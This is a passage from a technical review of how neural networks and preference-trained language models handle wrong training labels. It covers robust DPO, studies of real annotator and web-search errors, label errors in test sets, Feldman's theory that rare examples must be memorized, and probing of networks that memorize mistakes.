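Developers now use versions of these losses to train language models on human preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. Robust DPO assumes that every preference has the same probability ε of being flipped. As given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), its loss is

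[(1 − ε) × (DPO loss for the recorded preference) − ε × (DPO loss for the opposite preference)] / (1 − 2ε).

At ε = 0.2 this is the same backward correction as in the binary example. The guide suggests that an ε from 5% to 20% covers most real annotation noise. The raters in the length example fall within that range, but robust DPO would still make the model more confident in their bias.

In preference data, swapping the order of two answers also swaps the labels "first" and "second", so unequal error rates for the two labels can be reduced to a single rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves this and uses it to extend symmetric losses to preference data. The reduction deals with a rater's tendency to pick whichever answer comes first, but not with a preference for a feature that the answer keeps in either position, such as its length.

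*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) criticizes robust DPO and the related conservative DPO for using one flip rate for all pairs. Its own loss lets the rate depend on the prompt and the answers, so it could in principle represent a length bias. But those rates have to be estimated, and the recorded preferences alone aren't enough to separate a pair's flip rate from the true preference.

*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tests a preference method called GAPO on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. In one condition, the experimenters flipped preferences according to length so that the labels favored shorter answers. GAPO was more accurate on test pairs than dedicated noise-robust losses, both under this bias and under random flips. This suggests that a training method can limit the damage from a bias that affects some of the labels, even without modeling the bias. But if the biased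 labels outnumbered the right ones on a recognizable kind of pair, the model would need information from outside those labels to learn the right preference.

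## Studies of errors made by real annotators and web searches

Early stopping and noise-robust losses work well on random errors, but people and search engines tend to mislabel inputs that resemble the wrong class. Several teams have therefore trained networks on real labeling errors.

### Wrong labels from image searches

In *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2020), Jiang, Huang and colleagues ran the first experiments that varied the rate of real errors. They searched Google Images for the 100 ImageNet classes in Mini-ImageNet and the 196 car models in Stanford Cars. Three to five workers then judged each image on whether it showed the class searched for. The workers made about 800,000 annotations of 212,588 images and disagreed about only 11% of the images.

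The team made training sets with ten error rates, from 0% to 80%. For web errors, it replaced some of the original images with web images that the workers had rejected. For synthetic errors, it kept the images and changed their labels at random. The table shows accuracy on correctly labeled images after ordinary training with 40% wrong labels. Some networks started from random weights and others from weights already trained on ImageNet.

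| Dataset and starting weights | Synthetic errors: best | Synthetic errors: final | Web errors: best | Web errors: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, random | 56.9% | 43.5% | 64.5% | 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained | 81.6% | 61.0% | 80.7% | 74.0% |
| Stanford Cars, random | 40.4% | 37.2% | 77.4% | 76.9% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained | 69.3% | 56.8% | 82.2% | 81.4% |

Web errors did much less harm than synthetic errors by the end of training, and early stopping could have helped less with them. Stopping early could have gained at most the difference between best and final accuracy, which was 3 to 21 points with synthetic errors. With web errors, the difference was 7 to 10 points on Mini-ImageNet and less than one point on Stanford Cars.

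Jiang and colleagues suggest that web errors do less harm because the wrong images resemble the right ones. Another likely reason is that many of the wrong images show things outside the dataset's classes. A search for ladybugs also returns flies, and a network that learns to call flies ladybugs loses no accuracy on a test set without flies. Rolnick and colleagues saw a similar effect when they put random labels on pictures from another collection. The high accuracy therefore doesn't show that the networks resisted the wrong labels.

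The team concludes that networks "may not learn patterns first" under web noise. The small drop from best to final accuracy fits that conclusion, but it would also occur if the networks memorized the wrong labels late and lost little accuracy as a result. On Mini-ImageNet, the drop of 7 to 10 points suggests that the networks still learned patterns first to some extent.

Special training methods also improved accuracy less on web errors than on synthetic ones. The team's method, MentorMix, gives less weight to examples with a high loss and trains on blends of two images. On Mini-ImageNet with 50% wrong labels and random starting weights, it raised the best accuracy by 16.3 points for synthetic errors and 2.4 points for web errors. Pretraining helped far more. With 80% web errors, it raised the best accuracy from 48.8% to 76.3%. But Mini-ImageNet's classes come from ImageNet, so the pretrained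 network had already learned them from mostly correct labels.

### Labels from paid workers

For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. For CIFAR-10N, 747 people took part, and each of the 50,000 images received labels from three of them. The team rejected workers who answered in fixed patterns but did not use the correct labels to screen anyone.

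A single worker's label was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote of three reduced this to 9.0%. If every worker had erred independently and at the same rate on every image, the vote would have left at most 8.3% of labels wrong. The mistakes therefore clustered on some images, though difficult classes or careless workers could also have caused this. A "worst" set, which uses a wrong label wherever at least one worker gave one, has 40.2% of its labels wrong. The error rate was also 40.2% in CIFAR-100N, where one worker labeled each image with one of 100 classes.

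Wei and colleagues tested whether the errors depended on the image and not just its class. They divided each class's images into five clusters of similar pictures and compared how often workers gave each label in each cluster, then did the same with synthetic labels that had identical class-by-class error rates. The human labels varied between clusters much more than chance could explain, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of the ten classes in CIFAR-10N and about half the classes in CIFAR-100N. The CIFAR-100N clusters contain only about 100 images each, so the test could easily miss real differences there. Lim and colleagues describe one such cluster in CIFAR-10N, a tight group of deer pictures that workers often labeled "horse".

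The networks also fitted human errors more easily than synthetic errors at the same error rate. The next table gives test accuracy with about 40% wrong labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, human errors | CIFAR-10, synthetic errors | CIFAR-100, human errors | CIFAR-100, synthetic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.7% | 86.7% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| Forward correction | 79.8% | 86.9% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
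| Generalized cross-entropy | 80.7% | 87.1% | 56.7% | 57.2% |
| Label smoothing | 82.8% | 86.7% | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| Early-learning regularization | 83.6% | 81.9% | 58.9% | 60.0% |

On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy's accuracy was nine points lower with human errors than with synthetic ones. The other methods improved on cross-entropy by more when the errors were human. Generalized cross-entropy gained 3.0 points, compared with 0.4 on synthetic errors, and label smoothing gained 5.1 points, compared with almost nothing. Generalized cross-entropy therefore recovered only a third of the nine points. Early-learning regularization, which keeps a network close to its early predictions, ranked last on synthetic errors but first on human errors, where it recovered about two thirds. Its success suggests that the network's early predictions were still better than many of the workers' labels.

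More elaborate methods did better still. DivideMix, which trains two networks that each set aside suspicious labels for the other, reached 92.6% accuracy on the human errors, one percentage point below its result on synthetic ones. Training methods could therefore avoid most of the damage in CIFAR-10N without correct labels. On CIFAR-100, the type of error made little difference to any method in the table.

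### Errors in product listings and news text

The same defenses did much worse on errors made by online sellers. For *AlleNoise*, Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues (2024) collected 502,310 product titles from the shopping site Allegro, which had 5,692 product categories. Sellers had put 15% of the products in the wrong category, for example by listing a phone under batteries. The right categories were known from customer complaints or the site's own experts.

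A language model trained on correct categories classified 74.9% of new products correctly. With 15% synthetic errors, its accuracy was between 70.8% and 72.0%, depending on the kind of error. With the sellers' errors, it was 63.7%, a loss of 11 points instead of 3 or 4. Rączkowska and colleagues also checked mislabeled products that the model had not trained on. The model gave up to 70% of them the same wrong category as the seller had, but it rarely repeated synthetic errors, so it had learned a pattern in the sellers' mistakes.

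Early-learning regularization raised accuracy by about 1.3 points on synthetic errors that favored particular categories, but by only 0.01 points on the sellers' errors. None of the other methods, including a noise-robust loss, noticeably improved accuracy on the real errors, and three lowered it by 2 to 5 points. The network's early answers were probably no better than the recorded labels here, unlike on CIFAR-10N.

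*NoiseBench* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2024) compared how real and simulated labeling errors affect models trained to find the names of people, organizations and places in news articles. The real errors came from experts, crowd workers and automatic labelers, and the simulated ones copied how often each kind of name received each wrong label. Training on the experts' annotations, which had an error rate of 5.5%, lowered the model's score from 94.0 to 89.8 out of 100, while simulated errors at a similar rate lowered it to 93.7. Across all six sources, real errors lowered the score by an average of 2.5 points more than simulated ones did, although for one automatic source they lowered it less.

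The models fitted the real errors immediately and the simulated ones only after a delay, so real errors remove much of the early stage that early stopping relies on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, a 2026 study of labels generated from damaged inputs, reports a similar result. When a wrong label was plausible for the damaged input, networks fitted it as easily as a right one, and methods that rely on networks fitting wrong labels more slowly failed.

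A validation set with the same human errors as the training data can give misleading results. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) reports tests on tweets in which up to 20% of the labels were annotators' mistakes. With the harder kinds of mistake, measured performance seemed to improve as the errors increased, while true performance fell steadily.

Although some other comparisons find real errors more harmful, a model that classified how-to articles in *NoisywikiHow* (2023) did much better with real-world errors than with evenly spread synthetic ones at the same rate. But Rączkowska and colleagues object that manual cleaning had removed the natural errors from the dataset before its creators added artificial ones.

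### Errors in test sets

Test sets contain real errors too, and researchers can use them to see whether a model repeats its annotators' mistakes on images it hasn't seen. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched ten popular datasets for such errors. They used confident learning, which flags examples when a trained model assigns their recorded label a low probability. Five workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest datasets. The paper estimates that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% in MNIST to about 10% in the sketch dataset QuickDraw. The estimate for ImageNet's validation set was 6%, but experts also found errors in 16% of the images the method had not flagged, which puts the total near 20%.

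Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set. But the ranking nearly reversed on the 1,428 images for which workers agreed on a different label. On those images, the large network NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 went from last to first. ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 overall if such images made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

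Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more of the systematic errors, though they note that their results can't establish the cause. Part of the reversal comes from how they chose the images. No model can match both the old label and the new one, so a model that matches the old label on more images has fewer left on which it could match the new one. The suggested corrections also came from ResNet-50, which rose to second place.

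A newer audit, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), avoids this selection by relabeling all 50,000 validation images from scratch. It found about 12% of the original labels wrong. On single-object images whose original label was wrong, four models trained on ImageNet's labels matched the new label about 36% of the time. Three multimodal language models, which had not been trained specifically on those labels, did so about 46% of the time. Where the original label was right, the models trained on ImageNet matched it 94–97% of the time, compared with 77–81% for the language models. The annotators could see suggestions from other models, which may have favored the language models somewhat.

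The audit's figures also imply that EVA-02, the most accurate of the models trained on ImageNet's labels, repeated at least 1,370 of the 4,150 wrong labels on images that contain some ImageNet class, or about a third. It matched the original label on about 43,940 images, and at most 42,570 of those labels can have been right. In some of these cases, the model and the annotators may have independently confused two similar classes.

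Many other errors don't carry over at all. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and examined the 1,892 validation images where every classifier disagreed with the label. In 61% of the cases with a clear answer, the label was wrong. These cases make up about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the validation set, and none of the 66 classifiers reproduced any of them. Benchmarks made from images that models fail on therefore collect label errors. In ImageNet-Hard, for example, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet have no correct label.

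Systematic errors are also harder to find automatically. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), people reviewing a collection of scanned documents found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages. Confident learning estimated the error rate at only 2–6% and found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. The model it relied on had learned the labels' mistaken conventions, so it was confident in the wrong labels.

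### When there is no reference answer

All these measurements need a set of right answers, which usually comes from more careful annotators or from a vote. Voting corrects errors that annotators make separately, but it treats an error as correct if most of them make it. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers agreed on 60.27% of the images but were all right on only 59.79%, so they chose the same wrong label on about 240 images. In CIFAR-100N, the most common label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong.

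Even for photographs, the right answer can be a matter of opinion. Some of the "errors" in CIFAR-100N come from pictures of a man holding a flatfish, which are officially labeled "flatfish" but which workers labeled "man". Guo compared two human relabelings of ImageNet and found that their judgments of whether the original label was right matched for only 86% of images.

Labels on photographs are easy to check, because a more careful person can usually look again and see what is there. Developers also ask evaluators whether advice is sound or a long argument is correct, and for many of these questions no better-informed group can check the answers. Studies of this kind can't measure the errors in those judgments, and they are likely to miss errors that nearly everyone makes.

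## The theory that rare examples must be memorized

Methods that keep a network from fitting wrong labels can also keep it from fitting correct labels on unusual inputs. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman argues that this lowers accuracy on many real datasets, and that a learner must also memorize some wrong labels to reach the best possible accuracy on rare inputs.

### Examples that appear only once

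Feldman treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subpopulations, for instance different species photographed from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common. Many others form a long tail, each appearing only once or a few times in a dataset. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation in advance.

In the simplest version of the model, all inputs of one kind have the same label, each kind gets a random frequency from a fixed list, and the training set contains n examples. A singleton is an example whose kind appears only once in the training set. For singletons, Feldman's theorem says that

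test error ≥ lowest achievable test error + τ₁ × (number of singletons whose labels the learner doesn't fit).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind and E denotes an average. A kind with frequency α has a chance of nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ of appearing exactly once, so the ratio averages the frequencies using these chances as weights. The full theorem adds similar terms for kinds that appear twice or more.

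The proof starts from the fact that getting a kind wrong adds its frequency to the test error. The learner can't distinguish singletons of more frequent kinds from the rest, because each has appeared once and the labels contain no information about frequency. Each singleton it gets wrong therefore adds τ₁ to the test error on average. The learner can fit the singletons and still make its best guess about kinds it hasn't seen, so the best strategy is to fit every label.

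An example adapted from one in Feldman's paper shows the size of the effect. Half of all inputs belong to 500 uncommon kinds, each with a frequency of one in a thousand. The other half belong to 500,000 outlier kinds, each with a frequency of one in a million. Each kind has one of two labels, and one kind's label gives no clue to another's. A training set of 1,000 examples contains about 184 singletons from uncommon kinds and 500 from outlier kinds, which makes τ₁ about 0.00027.

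A learner that fits every label has a test error of 34.2%, because it has to guess on kinds it hasn't seen. If it also guesses on the 684 singletons, it gets about 342 of them wrong, which raises its test error by 342 × 0.00027, or 9.2 percentage points. Nearly all of this increase comes from the 184 uncommon kinds. Guessing only on the 500 outliers would add just 0.025 points, but the learner can't tell which singletons are outliers.

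### What the theorem assumes about the data

How much accuracy a model loses by guessing on singletons depends on whether the data include many kinds with a frequency near 1/n. Such kinds are rare enough to appear only once in the training set, but common enough to affect accuracy on new inputs. Suppose five common kinds, each making up 10% of all inputs, replace the 500 uncommon ones. The training set still contains about 500 singletons, but they are all outliers, and guessing on them lowers accuracy by only 0.025 points. Feldman proves that the lost accuracy is negligible whenever the frequencies have a wide enough gap around 1/n.

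Failing to memorize singletons raises the test error substantially under a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common one, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons, and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. If there are ten equally common classes, guessing on the singletons raises the test error from about 15% to about 22%. Feldman cites evidence that objects in photo collections have similar long-tailed frequencies. But the kinds that matter to a network need not match any category people recognize, so researchers can't simply count them.

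A second assumption is that fitting one example changes the learner's output for other inputs of the same kind. Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so fitting a training label can affect test error only through this link, and the benefit shrinks as the link weakens. Feldman shows that the link exists for nearest-neighbor rules when each kind forms a tight cluster, and for certain linear classifiers with many input dimensions. He expects deep networks to behave similarly.

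### When a wrong label is worth fitting

Feldman extends the theorem to labels that may be wrong. The error added by not fitting a singleton is then multiplied by a margin, which is the probability that the singleton's recorded label is right minus the probability of the most likely alternative. If evaluators flip 10% of the labels in the 1,000-example case at random, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and guessing on the singletons adds 7.4 points of error instead of 9.2. Fitting all the singletons is still better, even though the learner memorizes about 68 wrong labels.

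In real data, the other examples usually suggest what a singleton's label should be. Suppose nearly all the frogs in a dataset are green, and most small, bright blue objects are toy trucks. A photo of a blue poison dart frog correctly labeled "frog" contradicts this pattern, and so does a photo of a blue toy truck mislabeled "frog". A rule that rejects any label the rest of the data makes unlikely will reject both labels.

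With two classes and random errors, a learner should fit a singleton's label if the other examples make that label more probable than the evaluators' error rate. Suppose evaluators are wrong 5% of the time, and the learner estimates from the other examples that a picture has a 30% chance of showing a frog. If an evaluator labels it "frog", the probability rises to 89%, so the learner should fit the label. If the estimate had been 2%, the probability would rise to only 28%, and the learner should reject the label.

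The argument doesn't justify memorizing every mistake. When someone labels an ordinary green frog "truck", a network can learn the right label from many similar pictures. Feldman notes that memorizing the mistake is unnecessary in that case and can be harmful.

### Measuring memorization by leaving examples out

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They used Feldman's definition of a memorization score, which for training example i is

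Pr[the network gives example i its recorded label, after training on all the data] − Pr[the same, after training without example i].

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. An ordinary picture scores near 0, because a network would label it correctly even without training on it. A score near 1 means that the network fits the label only if the example is in the training set. The average score over the training examples is almost exactly the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy, so if a network fits every training label and gets 72% of test images right, the average is about 0.28.

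The influence of training example i on test example j is likewise the change in the chance that the network classifies j correctly when i is left out of training.

Measuring these quantities directly for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training set. About 2,800 networks had trained on any given image and about 1,200 had not, so Feldman and Zhang could compare the two groups for every image using the same 4,000 networks. They did the same with 4,000 networks for MNIST and 2,000 for ImageNet.

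On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had a memorization score above 0.25. On ImageNet, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Removing those ImageNet images from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The images with high scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled pictures, so the drop in accuracy is the net effect of removing all three kinds.

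The theory also predicts, more specifically, that single memorized examples should help with particular test examples. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
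| Different test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with only one such training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

They then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 in total. Overall test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Accuracy on the 888 test images in the pairs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. This fits the theory well, since each memorized image mainly helped with one or a few similar test images.

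Some of the benefit comes from how people assembled the datasets. The pairs with the largest effects, those with an influence above 0.4, made up less than a fifth of all pairs. They were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. Test sets also contain wrong labels, so in some pairs the training image may have helped the network match a wrong label that both images shared.

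### Later evidence, including from language models

Several later studies also found that memorized examples are useful. *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* (2024) reports that image networks trained without labels did worse on later tasks when their most memorized training examples were removed than when random ones were. *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) found that discarding up to 90% of the least informative examples sometimes did not lower test accuracy, whereas removing highly memorized ones lowered it substantially.

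In *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021), by contrast, removing the ImageNet examples with the least influence on their own predictions hurt accuracy more than removing those with the most. Feldman and Zhang instead compared removing memorized examples with removing random ones, and the 2021 paper's method approximates influence without retraining a network for every subset. Still, the result suggests that, at least on ImageNet, typical examples can contribute more to accuracy than memorized ones.

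There is less evidence for language models. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained six models of different sizes and adjusted the pressure to memorize by mixing the ordinary loss, in varying proportions, with a version that rewards extra confidence on the training text. For each of five question-answering benchmarks, they repeatedly inserted 50 questions with answers into the training data and held out the other 950. More pressure raised accuracy on the inserted questions in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, but accuracy on the held-out questions stayed about the same.

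Extra memorization therefore brought no general benefit. This doesn't contradict Feldman's theorem, which concerns the harm from memorizing too little. Zhang and Emami's models all memorized at least as much as they would under ordinary training, so the experiment couldn't measure that harm. The theory also predicts a gain on questions similar to the inserted ones, but the held-out questions weren't chosen for that similarity.

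Zhang and Emami also found that the models had more trouble recalling rare sequences than frequent ones, even under strong pressure to memorize. Language models may therefore be worst at memorizing the examples that the theory says are most important to memorize. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) traced how the Pythia models memorized both repeated and rare sequences, and how other training examples caused some of that memorization to fade. Their analysis does not show how much accuracy on new text depends on memorization.

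*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that a model that has memorized several rare features separately may also handle new inputs that combine them. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results carry over to typical datasets, and that memorization may lower accuracy when many labels are wrong. The benefit of memorizing rare examples is fairly well supported for image classifiers trained on mostly correct labels, but largely untested for language models.

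### Telling rare examples from mislabeled ones

If engineers could identify the mislabeled examples, they could remove them and let the network memorize the rest. Feldman's theorem doesn't completely rule this out. A mislabeled picture of an ordinary frog resembles many correctly labeled frog pictures, while a picture of a rare frog does not, and this difference can affect how a network learns each one.

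The common approach discards examples with a high loss early in training, but this also discards examples whose correct labels are hard to learn. In *Late Stopping*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) trained for longer instead of stopping early. For each example, they noted the first epoch by which the network had predicted the given label several times in a row. They removed the examples that reached this point last, retrained from scratch on the rest, and repeated the process.

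The test of the criterion used 45,000 training images, 40% of which had wrong labels. The table shows what percentage of the most suspicious images were mislabeled. Selecting images at random would give 40%.

| Dataset and errors | 5,000 learned last | 5,000 with highest loss | 15,000 learned last | 15,000 with highest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, evenly spread | 99.9% | 91.5% | 96.4% | 75.7% |
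| CIFAR-10, input-dependent | 99.3% | 77.3% | 78.5% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100, evenly spread | 98.9% | 84.7% | 94.6% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, input-dependent | 91.8% | 42.6% | 78.2% | 45.9% |

Learning time was the better criterion in every case, but it worked less well when errors depended on the input. Removing 15,000 images at once in the last row's setting would discard about 3,300 correct labels. The repeated procedure discards fewer. When it reduced the share of wrong labels from 40% to 20%, it lost 0.3% of the correct labels on CIFAR-10 with evenly spread errors, but 8.0% on CIFAR-100 with input-dependent errors.

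On CIFAR-10N's "worst" human labels, Late Stopping also halved the noise rate, while losing about 1% of the correct labels. Its test accuracy was 85.2%, compared with 77.7% for ordinary training. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't completely distinguish rare patterns from mislabeled examples and may remove some examples of rare subclasses. It also tends to keep mislabeled images that resemble their wrong class. The network learned these images earlier with their wrong labels than with corrected ones.

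In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of the data until it fitted every label. They then continued training on only the other half and recorded when the network stopped predicting the given label for each example in the first half. The network soon forgets the wrong label on a picture of a common kind, because the second half contains many similar pictures with the right label. It takes longer to forget a rare example, because little in the second half resembles it.

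Maini and colleagues scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen mislabeled example as more suspicious than a correctly labeled one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels flipped at random, forgetting time had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for simple learning time. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 0.87 and 0.70, and combining the two measures gave 0.93. Some other measures from ordinary training found wrong labels about as well as forgetting time did, but the measures differed in which correct labels they also flagged. Removing the examples that the network learned last lowered test accuracy, while removing those it forgot first could raise it.

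The method needs a suitable learning rate, since a network trained in very small steps may forget nothing. The theorem that explains it also assumes that the second half of the data has no mislabeled or rare examples. A network can also forget correct labels quickly. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, it soon forgot airplanes with green backgrounds and horses with blue ones. Their labels were right, but the network had learned to rely on the background, and the second half of the data strengthened that reliance. Forgetting time therefore shows which labels conflict with the patterns the network has learned, whether or not those labels are wrong.

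Newer methods use more of the training history. Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, keep an example if the network's confidence in the recorded label tends to rise faster than its confidence in every other label. On CIFAR-10N, this helped separate hard pictures of dogs from pictures of cats that workers had mislabeled "dog", although both had a high loss. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) gives a skin lesion example in which the network's uncertainty alone couldn't separate a mislabeled image from a difficult but correctly labeled one. Checking how often the network's answer matched the recorded label during training helped, because it matched some of the time for hard but correctly labeled images and rarely for mislabeled ones.

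Pan and colleagues' method, like most of the others, assumes that an image is more likely to be given its true label than any other, so it can keep a mistake that most annotators share.

### Errors too common to need memorizing

Limiting memorization is worthwhile when many labels are wrong and most inputs belong to common kinds, as in many of the experiments with artificial noise. It can do more harm than good when few labels are wrong and there are many rare kinds.

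Limiting memorization also lowers accuracy more on some examples than on others. Feldman points to training methods that guarantee privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the trained network. In the results he cites, these methods lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street. Part of this loss may come from other changes the methods make to training. But the examples that the resulting networks get wrong tend to be atypical, and the loss is larger for groups with little training data.

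These limits mostly don't apply to systematic errors, because a network can learn them without memorizing them. In the earlier example, 900 of 1,000 pictures of frogs on asphalt were labeled "truck". If one of the 900 were left out of training, the network would still call it a truck, so its memorization score is close to zero. The 100 correctly labeled pictures have high scores, because the network would call each of them a truck if it were left out. A filter based on learning or forgetting time would therefore remove them as probable mistakes, and training on the filtered data would make the network more confident in the error.

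The same could happen with ratings of chatbot answers. If most raters approve of a persuasive but wrong kind of answer, the few who notice the mistake will look like careless raters.

Evaluators can also make a predictable mistake about a kind of input that appears only once in the training data. A network can reproduce that mistake by memorizing the single wrong label and applying it to similar inputs. Preventing the network from memorizing examples that appear only once would avoid this, but it would also lose the correct labels on other rare inputs, because the network can't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

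## What is found inside networks that have fitted wrong labels

A network that labels a picture of a frog "truck" may have lost the information that it shows a frog, or it may still represent the frog in its middle layers and switch to "truck" only near the output. To tell these cases apart, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute for a given input. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a particular fact from the activations. They can also change some activations or weights and see how the output changes.

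### Wrong sums in small language models

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small Transformers from scratch on two tasks, with some of the training answers wrong. In the first task, the models added two four-digit numbers. The team replaced 2%, 5% or 10% of the 40,000 training answers with random numbers that differed from the true sum in every digit. In the second, the models answered two-step questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and 5% or 10% of the 6,400 training answers were wrong. The main results are for 5%, and the other rates gave similar results.

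The team mostly measured the first digit of each sum. By step 4,000 of training, the addition model got this digit right on nearly all the mislabeled problems, although its training data never included their true answers. After step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers. By the end of training it reproduced nearly all of them and still added correctly on new problems.

The right answer remained inside the model. Du and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, which shows what the model would output if it stopped there. One layer before the end, this gave the right first digit on about 50% of the mislabeled problems and the memorized wrong digit on about 10%. At the final layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The evidence was weaker for the two-step questions, where a probe on a middle layer identified the right person a little over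 30% of the time, against 5% by chance.

To answer the question about Adam correctly, a model has to work out that the mentor is Drew and then find Drew's crush. A memorized wrong answer doesn't require Drew, because the question alone identifies it. But when the team removed the information about the intermediate person that a linear probe could read, the model became much worse at reproducing its memorized wrong answers, and its accuracy on new questions fell even more. The memorized answers therefore depended partly on the computation that produces correct ones.

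The addition model memorized wrong answers through small shifts in existing neurons. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. The correct sum of 3536 and 4028 is 7564, but the training data listed it as 6108. After memorization, the neuron's activation on this problem fell from 2.07 to 0.18, while its response to other sums kept roughly the same pattern. Du and colleagues call such exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they restored the pre-memorization activations of neurons in the higher layers, the model lost much of its ability to reproduce the wrong answers but still got all the new sums right.

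This helps explain how a network can memorize mistakes without applying them elsewhere. But the wrong answers were random and fairly rare, and the models trained for hundreds of epochs. The team did repeat the layer-by-layer test on a half-billion-parameter model, also trained from scratch, and again found the right digit in earlier layers and the wrong one in later layers.

### Shared or separate neurons

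In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) found a cleaner division in a network with a single hidden layer. The network learned modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. With 35% of the training labels replaced at random, it fitted the wrong labels and still solved nearly all new problems.

Theorists know that in a correct solution to this task, each neuron's weights rise and fall in a regular wave, so the team ranked the neurons by how regular their weights were. When they removed the least regular neurons first, the network lost the memorized labels, but its accuracy on new problems stayed high. Removing the most regular neurons first destroyed its accuracy on new problems but left the memorized labels. With enough weight decay during training, almost no memorizing neurons remained, and the network gave the true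 answers even to the mislabeled training problems.

In image classifiers, memorized labels depend on few neurons, but these are hard to locate in advance. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels wrong. They then switched off channels, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across the image, until the network's answer for a given picture changed. This took about 5 channels on average for a mislabeled picture and about 16 for a correctly labeled one.

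Those channels were scattered over many layers. When the team reset a single layer and retrained it on only correctly labeled pictures, the network again gave nearly all the mislabeled pictures their wrong labels. This happened for most layers, because the rest of the network had kept enough information to reproduce those labels.

### Removing memorized mistakes

If the memorizing neurons are hard to find after training, engineers can reserve some beforehand. Maini and colleagues assigned each training example its own small set of neurons, which were active only when the network trained on that example. Other neurons were active for every example. After training, they switched off the reserved neurons.

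| Dataset | Wrong training labels reproduced | Correct training labels reproduced | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

The method removed nearly all the memorized mistakes, but on CIFAR-10 the network also lost 9% of the correct labels. Most of the lost examples were unusual, ambiguous, or mislabeled in the original dataset. Feldman's theory predicts this kind of loss. Test accuracy still rose, so removing the mistakes helped more than losing the rare examples hurt.

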